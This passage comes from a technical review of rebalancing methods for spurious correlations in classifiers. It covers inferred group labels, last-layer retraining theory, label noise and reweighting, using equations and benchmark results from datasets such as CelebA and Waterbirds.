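Errors in inferred labels are more systematic. On CelebA, Han and Zou found that GIC labelled some long-haired men as women, as well as some short-haired women as men. The long-haired men made up 8.3% of its gender errors. On Waterbirds, GIC tended to label a water background as land if it contained trees or other prominent land features. An inferred group of "blond men" would therefore contain few men with long hair. Upsampling copies only the images in the group, so the long-haired men left out of it would lose weight. In the 5% example above, each flagged image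 counts nearly ten times as much as an unflagged one, and the 36 missed men fall from 1.2% of the class to 0.7%.

How much harm it does to mislabel a woman as a man depends on which cues the hair-colour classifier uses. If it uses short hair as evidence against blondness, a short-haired blond woman helps correct that error as well as a man would, so mislabelling her does no harm. If it uses beards instead, including her doesn't help. The precision and recall of the group labels are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to predict whether rebalancing will work.

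Han and Zou argue that these errors even help when Mixup is the final step. Blending an image of a blond woman with one of a short-haired blond woman may give a result closer to a blond man than blending it with one of a long-haired man would. They suggest that this explains why GIC with Mixup outperformed LISA, which uses Mixup with oracle group labels, on CelebA. The evidence is thin, because GIC led by only 89.4% to 89.3% on that dataset and LISA scored higher on the other three.

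### A Gaussian model of last-layer retraining

The share of minority examples matters only insofar as it improves WGA. In *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024) relate the two using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

The model has two equally large classes and a spurious attribute with two values. A share m of each class is in the minority, and the minority of one class has the same attribute value as the majority of the other. Within each group, the network's features follow a normal distribution. The four groups have different means but the same covariance matrix Σ. Moving from class 0 to class 1 shifts the mean by the same vector u for either attribute value. Changing the attribute value shifts it by the same vector v in either class, where v points from the majority of class 1 to its minority. The four means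 therefore form a parallelogram. For the comparison of worst-group accuracies, Welfert and colleagues also assume that uᵀΣ⁻¹v = 0, so that the two shifts are at right angles once the features are rescaled by their covariance. The sizes of the shifts, in standard deviations, are

a = √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u) for the class and b = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) for the spurious attribute.

Retraining fits a linear score to the class labels 0 and 1 by least squares and predicts class 1 when the score exceeds ½. With unlimited data, the fitted weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(u − cv), where

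c = (1 − 2m) / (1 + m(1 − m)b²).

The number c measures how much the classifier relies on the spurious attribute. The proof in Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, gives the resulting worst-group accuracy as

WGA = N( (a² − cb²) / (2√(a² + c²b²)) ),

where N(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. (The lemma as printed has a different denominator, apparently a slip.) Stromberg and colleagues also relax the normal distributions to symmetric ones, with the matching distribution function in place of N.

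If the groups are balanced, then m = ½ and c = 0, so the classifier does not use the spurious attribute and its WGA is N(a/2). Any other value of c shrinks the numerator or enlarges the denominator, so this is the highest WGA a linear classifier of this form can reach.

Upweighting and subsampling both reach this optimum. Upweighting multiplies each group's loss by the inverse of its share of the data, so the expected loss becomes a plain average over the four groups. Subsampling produces the same average by making the groups equal in size. Welfert and colleagues prove this equivalence for any loss and any data distribution, and extend it to squared loss with DFR's ℓ1 penalty. In the Gaussian model, Mixup within each class also reaches the same WGA.

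Results on real data agreed reasonably well with the theory. On CelebA, retraining the last layer on the unbalanced validation set gave a worst-group accuracy of 43.3%, compared with 80.7% after subsampling, 78.3% after upweighting and 77.1% after Mixup. The subsampling result varied by 3.1 points between runs, so the three balancing methods are hard to rank.

### Noise in the group labels

Stromberg and colleagues then add errors to the model. They flip each example's spurious attribute label with probability p, regardless of its class or features, and balance the groups with the flipped labels. The minority label then has a recall of 1 − p and wrongly flags a share p of the majority, so f = (1 − p)m + p(1 − m). Their formula for the true minority share after balancing is, in the notation used here,

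m′ = (1 − p)m / (2f) + pm / (2(1 − f)).

This is qπ + (1 − q)ω with q = ½. The 20% row of the CelebA table above, where recall is 80%, is the case p = 0.2. Balancing on noisy labels has the same effect as training on clean data with minority share m′, so substituting m′ into the expression for c gives the worst-group accuracy.

Stromberg and colleagues illustrate the model with classes 4.6 standard deviations apart, attribute values 15.8 apart, and 4% of each class in the minority. The formulas give the following values for these settings.

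| Labels flipped | True minority share after balancing | WGA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 22.2% | 97.4% |
| 10% | 13.9% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 84.8% |
| 30% | 5.3% | 67.9% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 46.4% |

The minority share drops steeply with the first few label errors, but WGA stays high until there are many more. The classifier does not need exact balance here, because the classes are far enough apart that some reliance on the spurious attribute does little harm. This depends on how well the features separate the classes. If the classes were only 3 standard deviations apart, perfect labels would give a WGA of 93.3%, and flipping 5% of them would lower it by ten points.

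At p = ½ the labels carry no information, so balancing has no effect. Stromberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, WGA falls steadily towards this no-balancing baseline as p rises, equally for upweighting and subsampling, but never drops below it. The guarantee relies on symmetric noise, which keeps f below ½. A method that over-flags, as JTT does on CelebA, can break that condition. *Fairness-Enhancing Data Augmentation Methods for Worst-Group Accuracy* (Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar, 2025) also compares the balancing methods under label noise.

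To test the prediction on real data, Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer on half of each validation set, with attribute labels flipped at random. They used the other half, with its true group labels, to choose the settings. The table gives WGA in per cent. The last row shows RAD, their own method, which does not use group labels in training.

| Last-layer retraining | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
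|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 87.4 | 44.3 | 58.6 | 65.4 |
| Classes upweighted | 91.4 | 73.9 | 81.5 | 65.1 |
| Groups upweighted, true labels | 90.9 | 86.1 | 81.1 | 74.3 |
| Groups upweighted, 5% flipped | 91.0 | 82.6 | 81.0 | 69.2 |
| Groups upweighted, 10% flipped | 91.0 | 82.4 | 80.9 | 66.2 |
| Groups upweighted, 20% flipped | 90.9 | 78.7 | 80.7 | 65.9 |
| RAD | 92.5 | 83.5 | 81.6 | 68.5 |

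On CelebA, balancing the groups with 20% of the labels wrong raises worst-group accuracy from 44.3% to 78.7%, but most of that gain needs no group labels, since balancing the classes alone gives 73.9%. True group labels add another 12 points to class balancing, and flipping 20% of the labels removes about three fifths of those 12 points.

MultiNLI is more sensitive to label errors. Class balancing does not help there because the classes are already nearly equal in size, and flipping 10% of the labels removes almost all the benefit of group balancing. Only 2.2% of the entailment examples contain a negation word. By the formula above, balancing with 10% of the labels flipped raises that share to about 9%, far short of half.

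Noise has no visible effect on the other two datasets. Waterbirds' validation backgrounds are already balanced within each class, so flipping labels at random leaves them balanced. On CivilComments, balancing the groups is no better than balancing the classes, so noise has no extra benefit to remove.

### RAD

Stromberg and colleagues conclude that it is safer to ignore group labels that may be noisy. RAD (Regularized Annotation of Domains) instead looks for minority examples using the mistakes of a deliberately crude classifier. It fits a linear classifier to the frozen features of the unbalanced held-out data, with an ℓ1 penalty so strong that the classifier uses only a few features. It flags every example this classifier gets wrong, then retrains the last layer on all the held-out data, multiplying the loss of each flagged example by a constant.

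The reasoning reverses that of DFR, where an ℓ1 penalty on balanced data favours features that work in every group. On unbalanced data, a strong penalty should favour the spurious features, since they predict the class for most examples, and the model should then misclassify minority examples. When Stromberg and colleagues replaced ℓ1 with the more common ℓ2 penalty (which shrinks weights without setting them to zero) in the flagging step, WGA dropped from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments, but barely changed on Waterbirds.

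With true labels, upweighting the groups beats RAD by 2.6 points on CelebA. RAD does better than upweighting once 5% of the labels are wrong, and better than subsampling at 10%. This comparison favours RAD somewhat, because the random label flips never affect it. RAD's own flags contain errors that depend on what the images look like, and (q − f)(π − ω) applies to these flags as it does to any other inferred labels. Stromberg and colleagues also used true group labels to choose RAD's two penalty strengths and its upweighting factor.

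Wrong *class* labels cause a different problem. If someone labels a dark-haired woman as blond, a classifier that correctly predicts "not blond" appears to be wrong, so RAD flags the image. A few such labeling errors can crowd true minority images out of the flagged set. In a separate paper, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) propose a correction for noisy class labels that can be added to last-layer retraining methods.

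### Balancing by loss

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduces EVaLS (Environment-based Validation and Loss-based Sampling), which leaves out the examples whose group is hardest to guess. Within each class, EVaLS keeps only the k held-out examples with the highest loss under an ERM model and the k with the lowest, then retrains the last layer on them. The high-loss examples should come largely from the minority and the low-loss examples from the majority.

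Proposition 3.1 of the paper concerns when such a selection can be balanced. For examples of one class, let L be the ERM model's score for that class, so that a low L means a high loss. Suppose that L is normally distributed in both groups, with mean μ_min and standard deviation σ_min in the minority, μ_maj and σ_maj in the majority, and μ_min < μ_maj. The minority's share is m ≤ ½. Ghaznavi and colleagues prove that there are cut-offs α and β for which the examples with L below α or above β contain both groups equally if

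- σ_min ≥ σ_maj, or
- σ_min < σ_maj, the minority outnumbers the majority below the point where the majority's density overtakes its own, and

m ≥ sigmoid( −(μ_maj − μ_min)² / (2(σ_maj² − σ_min²)) − ln(σ_maj/σ_min) ),

where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

For the selection to be balanced, the minority's surplus in the high-loss tail must equal the majority's surplus in the low-loss tail. Moving β can make the majority's surplus any small positive number, so balance is possible whenever some α gives the minority a surplus. If the minority's scores are more spread out than the majority's, the minority always outnumbers the majority far enough into the high-loss tail, however rare it is. If they are less spread out, the majority outnumbers the minority at the extreme, and the minority can have a surplus only in a limited range. That range exists only if the minority is common enough or far enough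 from the majority. For example, if the majority's spread is 1.5 times the minority's, the inequality requires a minority share of at least 12% when the means are two minority standard deviations apart, and at least 1.8% when they are three apart.

Ghaznavi and colleagues checked the condition on both Waterbirds classes and on CelebA's blond class. The minority group had the larger standard deviation in all three, though the difference was small in one Waterbirds class (6.31 versus 6.23). In CelebA's blond class, men had a mean score of −1.02 and a standard deviation of 7.64, compared with 6.42 and 6.48 for women.

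The proposition guarantees that some pair of cut-offs will work, but not that taking equal numbers from the two tails will. Ghaznavi and colleagues take the same number of examples, k, from each tail for simplicity, and try several values of k. The minority share of the selected examples is then (π + ω)/2, where π is now the minority share of the high-loss tail and ω is the minority share of the low-loss tail. The selection is therefore balanced only if the minority share of the high-loss tail equals the majority share of the low-loss tail.

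CelebA's fitted distributions fall well short of this. If all 3,056 blond validation images were available, the 100 with the highest loss would be about 41% men and the 100 with the lowest loss about 1%, so the combined selection would be 21% men. Taking only 20 from each tail would raise the figure to about 35%. An exactly balanced selection is possible, but it would have to contain fewer than 60 images, and the largest such selections would consist almost entirely of high-loss images. These figures depend on the extreme tails, where a normal curve is least reliable. If they are roughly right, EVaLS on CelebA makes the minority several times more common without balancing the groups, much as upsampling with a 5% error rate does.

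### Assumptions of the models

Unlike CelebA, the Gaussian model has two classes of equal size, each with a minority group, so it leaves out the class imbalance that accounted for most of the gain on that dataset. In the model, retraining on data as skewed as the training set would also have no effect, since the least-squares solution would be the same. But Hill and colleagues found that last-layer retraining can raise WGA even on imbalanced held-out data.

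Unlimited data is a stronger assumption for this subject. It makes upweighting and subsampling identical, and it makes copies of an image as valuable as new images, which they are far from being for CelebA's few blond men. Welfert and colleagues also give bounds for finite samples. The squared error in the fitted weights shrinks at least as fast as 1/n for upweighting and 1/n_min for subsampling, where n is the size of the dataset and n_min is the size of its smallest group. In their simulations, the two methods converged at similar rates except on very small samples, where subsampling did worse.

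Subsampling can also help when samples are small. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. When the data have heavy tails, a larger group tends to contain more extreme examples, which push the boundary towards the smaller group. Subsampling to equal group sizes removes this distortion. A theoretical model that assumes unlimited data cannot reproduce this effect.

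The model assumes that label noise is independent of the features, so the missed men are a random sample of all men. The men GIC misses have long hair, and the formulas for WGA do not cover errors that depend on the features. They also do not cover readjustment, where the copies never enter the classifier's loss. In readjustment, (q − f)(π − ω) still gives the make-up of the enlarged set, but the effect on WGA depends on how GIC responds to the change.

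## Which groups to upsample, and by how much

In the readjustment test, Han and Zou raised the two smallest inferred groups to the size of the second largest, and did not compare this rule with any other. The best rule depends on what the enlarged set is for. Comparison data only has to differ from the training set in how the class relates to the spurious attribute, so making the groups equal in size has no special value. When the set is used for retraining, a group with few distinct examples can get too much weight.

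### Four choices on CelebA

The table below shows the results of applying four rules to CelebA's validation set, using the true group labels. The first copies images of blond men until there are as many as there are of blond women, as in the comparison set C3. The second is GIC's rule. The third copies images until each of the four groups has 8,535 images. The fourth copies every blond image about 5.5 times, regardless of group, until the two classes are equal in size. The last column gives GIC's spurious term for gender, which measures how much the blond share within each gender differs from that in the training set.

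| Groups enlarged | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men | All blond | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 41.7% | 14.5% | 0.9% | 15.4% | 0.0002 |
| Smallest only | 37.8% | 36.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 25.5% | 0.09 |
| Two smallest (GIC) | 25.6% | 24.8% | 24.8% | 24.8% | 49.6% | 0.33 |
| All, to equal size | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 0.33 |
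| Classes only | 25.4% | 24.6% | 47.0% | 3.0% | 50.0% | 0.22 |

GIC's rule is almost the same as equalising all the groups, because the two non-blond groups are already close in size. In the last row, copying all blond images equally leaves women at 94% of the blond class, yet the divergence reaches two thirds of its value under GIC's rule. A large divergence therefore doesn't prove that a rule has reduced the gender imbalance.

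All four rules change the class proportions. GIC's rule does so because it ranks groups by size across the whole dataset instead of within each class. On CelebA, GIC's rule enlarges both blond groups, although blond women are the large majority of their class. On CivilComments, the two smallest groups are the toxic ones, and raising them to the size of the second largest group would increase the toxic share from 11% to 43%. On MultiNLI, the rule would pick two true minority groups, the "entailment" and "neither" pairs that contain a negation word, but raising each to 26,655 pairs would cut the share of contradictions from 33% to 20%.

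### How class proportions mislead the spurious term

GIC's spurious term relies on a legitimate feature having the same relation to the class in both datasets. Han and Zou treat this as true of any invariant attribute. It holds under all four rules if the feature determines the class exactly, but few features do. Bayes' rule gives the odds of blond hair for an image with feature value s:

P(blond | s) / P(non-blond | s) = [ P(blond) / P(non-blond) ] × [ P(s | blond) / P(s | non-blond) ].

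GIC's rule raises the first factor on the right more than fivefold, so the odds on the left rise by the same multiple for every feature whose distribution within each class doesn't change.

Suppose a hypothetical cue, a light tone in the hair region, appears in 80% of blond images and 10% of non-blond ones, whatever the person's gender. Blond people make up 58% of the images with this cue in the training set and 89% in the set enlarged by GIC's rule. The cue is legitimate, but under the spurious term, this change counts as evidence that the cue is spurious.

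The size of the effect follows from splitting the divergence of the pair (y, s) in two ways, as Han and Zou do in their proof for unlabelled data:

KL(y | s) = KL(y) + KL(s | y) − KL(s).

If only the class proportions change, KL(s | y) is zero and the spurious term becomes KL(y) − KL(s). KL(y) is the same for every attribute. KL(s) measures how much the attribute's frequency shifts between the datasets, and it is larger for attributes that better predict the class. The spurious term is therefore highest for attributes that are independent of the class. The next table gives the term's value for gender, a coin flip and the hair-tone cue.

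| Groups enlarged | Gender | Coin flip | Hair-tone cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest only | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Two smallest (GIC) | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| All, to equal size | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Classes only | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Gender leads the coin flip by about 0.06 nats under each of the first three rules, while the coin flip leads when only the classes are balanced. GIC's correlation term favours gender by another 0.06 nats, but Han and Zou multiplied the spurious term by γ = 10 on CelebA. With that weight, the exact objective would be 2.7 for the coin flip and 2.3 for gender.

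Copying blond women is the hardest part of GIC's rule to justify. Raising only the blond men to 8,276 would give 0.25 nats for gender and 0.15 for the coin flip. Raising the blond women as well would add 0.08 for gender but 0.12 for the coin flip. The one remaining argument for copying them is that it discourages GIC from simply detecting blond hair.

### Rebalancing within classes

A rule that keeps the class proportions fixed would avoid the problem. What follows is analysis, since nobody appears to have tested such a rule with GIC. Let n_y be the number of validation examples in class y, n_{y,s} the number of those with inferred attribute s, and k the number of attribute values. Each example gets the weight

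w = n_y / ( k · n_{y,s} ).

In CelebA's validation set, each blond man would count 8.4 times and each blond woman 0.53 times, while the weights of non-blond images would stay within 2% of one. The blond share would remain 15.4%. The spurious term would then be 0.06 nats for gender and at most 0.0001 for the coin flip and the hair-tone cue. The gap between gender and the coin flip would be no larger than under GIC's rule, but almost nothing else in the photographs would produce a divergence. It is unclear whether the small network that estimates the divergence would reliably detect 0.06 nats.

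The minority group can also have more than an equal share of the comparison data. If the weights reversed the actual proportions in the blond class, making it 94% men and 6% women, the gender term would be 0.32 nats, with the class proportions still unchanged. That is as much as GIC's rule produces, and all of it comes from the difference in gender proportions.

Both versions depend on the quality of the inferred labels. Suppose again that a method finds 80% of blond men and wrongly flags 5% of blond women. Only about half of the flagged images would then show men, so upweighting them could not raise men above about half of the class. Weighting the flagged images to half of the class would give gender 0.02 nats instead of 0.06. With the same errors, GIC's rule would still show 0.28 nats, but the coin flip would have 0.27. The total divergence would therefore look healthy even though the set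 barely distinguishes gender from chance.

### The cost of repetition

Raising 182 photographs to 8,276 repeats each about 45 times and adds no information about what blond men look like. The effective sample size puts a number on this. It is the number of equally weighted, independent examples that would estimate an average as precisely as the weighted ones do. For a blond class made up equally of the two groups, it is

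1 / ( 0.5²/182 + 0.5²/2,874 ) ≈ 685.

The 16,552 blond images in GIC's enlarged set therefore give about as much precision as 685 independent images would, and almost all of the imprecision comes from the 182 images of men. The effective size stays at about 685 whether those images are copied 45 times or 450 times, as long as men make up half of the class.

The damage depends on which classifier trains on the copies. In readjustment, only GIC's small attribute classifier does. It could still learn quirks of these particular photographs, such as stage lighting, that seem to distinguish the two datasets. In retraining, the copies enter the final classifier's loss, and a flexible model can memorise them. An example is the collapse that LaBonte and colleagues saw when they upsampled the smaller class over long runs.

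Removing images can also break the link between class and attribute. Randomly removing non-blond men until about 540 of the 8,276 remain would leave 25% of men blond, the same share as among women. The spurious term for gender would be 0.09 nats, the same as when only blond men are copied, and no image would be repeated. But this would discard about 7,700 photographs, and GIC did badly on CMNIST when Han and Zou gave it little comparison data.

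### Weights for limited data

For retraining, the best weights depend on the number of distinct examples. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) argue in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts* that weights chosen to make the groups count equally are usually wrong for a finite dataset. Such weights remove bias but ignore variance, which is how much the fitted model would change with a different sample of training data.

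They work this out for linear regression. There are two groups, and the outcome depends on d features in the same way in both, except that one group has the baseline a₁ and the other a₀. The noise has variance σ². Group 1 makes up a share p_tr of the n training examples and p_te of the test data. The weights make it count as a share p in the fit. For large n, the expected squared error on the test data is approximately σ² plus two terms:

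bias² = [ p_te(1 − p)² + (1 − p_te)p² ] (a₁ − a₀)²

variance = σ² [ p²/p_tr + (1 − p)²/(1 − p_tr) ] (d + 1)/n.

The bias is smallest at p = p_te, where the weights match the test data. The variance is smallest at p = p_tr, where every example has the same weight. (The bracket in the variance, divided by n, is one over the effective sample size.) The best compromise is

p* = (p_te + η p_tr) / (1 + η), with η = σ²(d + 1) / [ n (a₁ − a₀)² p_tr(1 − p_tr) ].

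When the minority is small, n·p_tr(1 − p_tr) is close to the number of minority examples, so η is roughly the number of features per distinct minority example, scaled by the noise. With the proportions of CelebA's blond validation images, an equal-group target and σ² = (a₁ − a₀)², the best share of men is 40% with 50 features and 17% with 500. These figures are illustrations, not recommended settings, because hair colour is a yes-or-no outcome and real features are not this simple. They suggest that the best amount of upsampling can be well short of equal groups, which fits the fall in WGA near equal groups on MultiNLI.

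In practice the formula is not available, so Holstege and colleagues search for the weights:

1. Split the data into a part for fitting and a part for validation.
2. Start from the standard group weights and fit the last layer of the network.
3. Measure the loss on the validation part, with the groups weighted as in the test data.
4. Calculate how that loss would change if each group weight changed slightly and the last layer were refitted. The implicit function theorem gives this slope without any actual refitting.
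5. Adjust the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, refit, and repeat 100 or 200 times.
6. Keep the weights with the lowest validation loss.

There are only a few group weights, which limits how far the search can overfit the validation part.

Holstege and colleagues added this search to five methods and tested them on Waterbirds, CelebA and a two-class version of MultiNLI with 50,000 training pairs. They split Waterbirds at random, so its validation set lacked the usual balanced backgrounds. Group DRO, one of the five methods, gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest current loss. Each entry gives WGA, averaged over five runs, with the standard weights and then with the optimised ones.

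| Method | Group labels for training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upweighting | oracle | 82.6 → 85.4 | 85.7 → 87.0 | 72.1 → 76.1 |
| Subsampling | oracle | 81.9 → 85.5 | 87.6 → 83.3 | 73.1 → 74.2 |
| DFR | oracle | 82.3 → 84.0 | 81.0 → 81.2 | 78.2 → 79.7 |
| Group DRO | oracle | 84.3 → 88.5 | 85.3 → 89.7 | 75.7 → 76.4 |
| JTT | inferred | 79.3 → 84.9 | 79.2 → 75.6 | 72.4 → 76.2 |

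Worst-group accuracy (WGA) rose in 13 of the 15 cases, and both exceptions were on CelebA. For subsampling, the search minimised a loss that weights all groups equally, not the worst group's loss. Accuracy averaged over the groups stayed at about 89% while WGA dropped by 4.3 points, so the new weights mostly moved errors between groups.

Only the JTT row uses inferred groups, and its fall on CelebA is harder to explain because the search there did aim at the worst group. Holstege and colleagues replaced JTT's single upweighting factor with a separate weight for each inferred group. WGA did not improve even on the validation data, so they conclude that the search found no better weights than JTT's usual tuning had. The inferred groups may also have contributed to the fall. Blond women dominated JTT's CelebA error set in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so the worst *inferred* group need not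 be the one that contains most of the blond men. But JTT gained 5.6 points on Waterbirds and 3.8 on MultiNLI, so inferred labels do not rule out a benefit.

The theory predicts larger gains on smaller datasets. Holstege and colleagues tested this by repeating the upweighting experiment on smaller subsets of CelebA. The gain was largest with about 10% of the data and smaller with 5%, probably because the validation set was then too small to choose the weights reliably. On CelebA, 5% of the validation set would contain only about nine blond men.

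### A weight for every example

Group weights give every example in a group the same weight. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSR, which gives each example its own weight. GSR needs true group labels only for a small target set. The examples it reweights have no group labels, and GSR does not infer any.

GSR first trains a network on one part of the unlabelled data and freezes all but its last layer. It then fits the last layer to the other part, starting with equal weights, and calculates for each example i how a slightly higher weight would change the loss on the target set:

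−∇L_target(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ).

Here θ stands for the fitted last-layer weights, ∇ℓᵢ is the slope of the example's loss, ∇L_target is the slope of the target loss, and H describes how sharply the weighted training loss curves around the fit. A negative value means the example helps, so GSR increases its weight. GSR makes this calculation for each target group, gives more weight to groups with high error rates, refits the last layer, and repeats. An earlier method, MAPLE, in effect left out H⁻¹ and compared the two slopes directly. Qiao and colleagues argue that this is inaccurate because it ignores how the rest of the data constrains the fit. Including H is computationally practical here because GSR refits only the last layer.

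On average, GSR's WGA was 1.0 point higher than that of the best earlier method with the same number of group labels. The gain is small, but GSR avoids a weakness of inferred groups. It can upweight a photograph of a short-haired blond woman because of its effect on the target loss, whereas a method that upsamples inferred groups would first have to label her a man. GSR depends on the quality of its target set, as other methods depend on the precision and recall of their inferred groups. If the target set contains few blond men, or they are mislabeled, the weights will be wrong.

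### Unequal groups that work as well as equal ones

Unequal group sizes can also be a good target, even when data is plentiful. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (November 2026), Pan, Wang and colleagues calculated the accuracy of the best linear classifier for 117,649 mixtures of four groups, using a Gaussian model much like the one for last-layer retraining. They scored each mixture by adjusted accuracy, the plain average of the four group accuracies. Equal groups scored 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixtures scored above 91.8%. When they trained image networks on 343 mixtures of a synthetic version of Waterbirds, the best tenth reached 95.9% to 96.6%, compared with 95.3% for equal groups.

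The model also gives the direction in which a small change in the mixture raises adjusted accuracy fastest, which often differs from the direction towards equal groups. Pan and colleagues compared the two directions on four datasets, using three skewed starting mixtures for each, chosen because the model predicted a clear difference there. After 15 steps with the same amount of data, following the model gave a higher WGA than moving towards equal groups in all 12 cases. On a subset of CelebA, WGA was 80.2% against 69.3%, 64.0% against 51.8%, and 76.9% against 75.5%.

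They also used the model to set the target for upsampling, in a synthetic Waterbirds set of 9,000 images:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Adjusted accuracy | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,124 | 28 | 6,404 | 1,444 | 76.6% | 37.6% |
| Upsampled to equal size | 6,404 | 6,404 | 6,404 | 6,404 | 76.8% | 36.6% |
| Upsampled to the model's target | 5,799 | 857 | 6,404 | 811 | 82.1% | 54.1% |

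Upsampling to equal group sizes repeated each image in group 2 about 229 times and did not help. The model's target repeated each one about 31 times and raised WGA by 16.5 points over the original. Groups 1 and 2 form one class, groups 3 and 4 form the other, and groups 1 and 3 share a background. In the model's target, that background appears in 87% of the first class's images and 89% of the second's. The classes are nearly equal in size and the background barely predicts the class, although the smallest group is an eighth of the size of the largest. When one background is rare in both classes, this kind of balance requires far fewer repeated images than equal group sizes. On CelebA, it would avoid few repeats without dropping images, because half of the non-blond people are men.

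Pan and colleagues also report a gain for subsampling, but the figures cannot be right as printed. With equal groups, they list an adjusted accuracy of 77.7% and a WGA of 83.7%, but adjusted accuracy is an average over the groups, so it cannot be lower than the accuracy of the worst group.

All of this used oracle labels. The method needs them to count the examples in each group and to estimate how easily a network separates the classes and the spurious attribute, which Pan and colleagues inferred from accuracy on each true group in the test set. Inferred groups would distort both steps. A cruder version, which uses only the sign of each change and so tolerates errors in the separability estimates, might work better with inferred groups, but they tested it only against errors in those estimates, not against wrong group labels.

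### When reweighting moves errors between groups

Another study from November 2026 found a cost in a setting where the group truly predicts the outcome. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated a medical event in two groups of people, with known group membership and correct outcome labels. They used a standard scheme by Kamiran and Calders, which gives each person the weight

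w = P(group) · P(outcome) / P(group, outcome).

These weights make group and outcome independent without changing the size of each group or the overall frequency of the outcome. On CelebA's validation set, each blond man would get a weight of about seven, so the scheme closely resembles rebalancing within classes.

The harm was greatest when one group made up 20% of the population and had the event more often, at 13.5% compared with 10%. Over 3,000 simulated datasets, reweighting a logistic regression raised the share of this group's cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in miss rates between the two groups narrowed from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from the minority doing worse. With a decision tree, the gap reversed. The groups had almost equal miss rates before reweighting, and the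 minority's was 4.3 points higher afterwards. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for all six kinds of classifier Ionescu and colleagues tried.

The cause is a shift in the predictions for each group. In a large sample, if a correctly specified logistic regression includes group membership as a feature, reweighting shifts the log-odds for group g by

logit P(event) − logit P(event | g),

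where logit(t) = ln(t/(1 − t)). Each group moves towards the overall rate. That rate lies close to the larger group's own, so the smaller group moves further.

Worst-group accuracy would not reveal this harm. In the logistic regression, the majority's cases were harder to detect than the minority's both before and after reweighting. With the four combinations of group and outcome as the groups, accuracy on the worst one rose from about 59% to 61%, so reweighting would count as a modest success.

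On CelebA the shift helps the minority group, blond men. Men are blond less often than people overall, so by the same formula reweighting would make a model much more likely to classify a man as blond, and somewhat less likely to classify a woman as blond. Accuracy would fall for blond women and non-blond men, but an ERM model classifies both far better than it classifies blond men. A practitioner with inferred groups would have trouble checking whether the same is true of another dataset, because each inferred group's error rate combines examples that the shift helps with examples that it hurts.

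## Experiments that set the group proportions of held-out data

With oracle labels, researchers can give held-out data any group proportions and measure how WGA changes. These experiments show how much balance helps when the labels are correct. They also suggest an upper limit on the gain from inferred labels, since rebalancing with incorrect labels only partly achieves the intended balance.

### How much minority data retraining needs

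In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues varied the share of minority examples in the held-out data while keeping its total size constant. They started with equal groups, as in DFR, which on CelebA meant 92 images from each of the four groups. They then replaced some of the blond men with blond women. At the 25% setting, 23 of the 92 blond men remained, alongside 161 blond women. They retrained the last layer of an ERM model on each version. On the other datasets, they varied the groups that ERM classified worst. For CivilComments, these were toxic comments that mention an identity, which are the larger group in their class.

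| Share of the worst group kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 53.5 | 61.1 | 75.3 | 67.3 |
| 12.5% | 63.1 | 72.0 | 75.5 | 67.6 |
| 25% | 73.6 | 78.2 | 75.5 | 67.8 |
| 50% | 83.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 67.9 |
| 100% | 90.4 | 88.7 | 76.1 | 68.3 |
| ERM without retraining | 72.4 | 44.1 | 63.8 | 67.4 |

On CelebA, increasing the share of the 92 minority-group men included from 2.5% to 25% (23 men) raised worst-group accuracy (WGA) by 17 points, and including the other 69 raised it by another 10.5. Waterbirds needed more minority data, and retraining lowered WGA at the lowest settings, probably because fewer than ten minority images remained. On CivilComments and MultiNLI, WGA rose by only about one point over the whole range, less than the variation between runs.

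LaBonte and colleagues write that the first 25% of the worst-group data brought, on average, 67% of the total gain over ERM. But the average in their table is 56%, with values from 7% on Waterbirds to 95% on CivilComments. Because the values vary so much, neither average is much help in predicting the result on a new dataset.

### The share of the gain that needs no group labels

In the top row of the table, with only two or three blond men in the held-out data, WGA on CelebA was already 17 points above that of ERM. Balancing the classes probably accounts for most of this gain, since half of the images in every version of the held-out data showed blond people, compared with 15% of the original data.

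LaBonte and colleagues tested class balancing separately by retraining on half of each validation set and sampling every class equally often. This method requires no group labels.

| Last-layer retraining | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Classes balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Groups balanced (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

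Averaged over the four datasets, class balancing reached 94% of DFR's WGA, compared with 76% without any balancing. Expressing the results as percentages of DFR's WGA makes class balancing look more uniformly successful than it was. Class balancing closed the entire WGA gap between no balancing and DFR on Waterbirds, but 94% of it on CivilComments, 71% on CelebA and 2% on MultiNLI.

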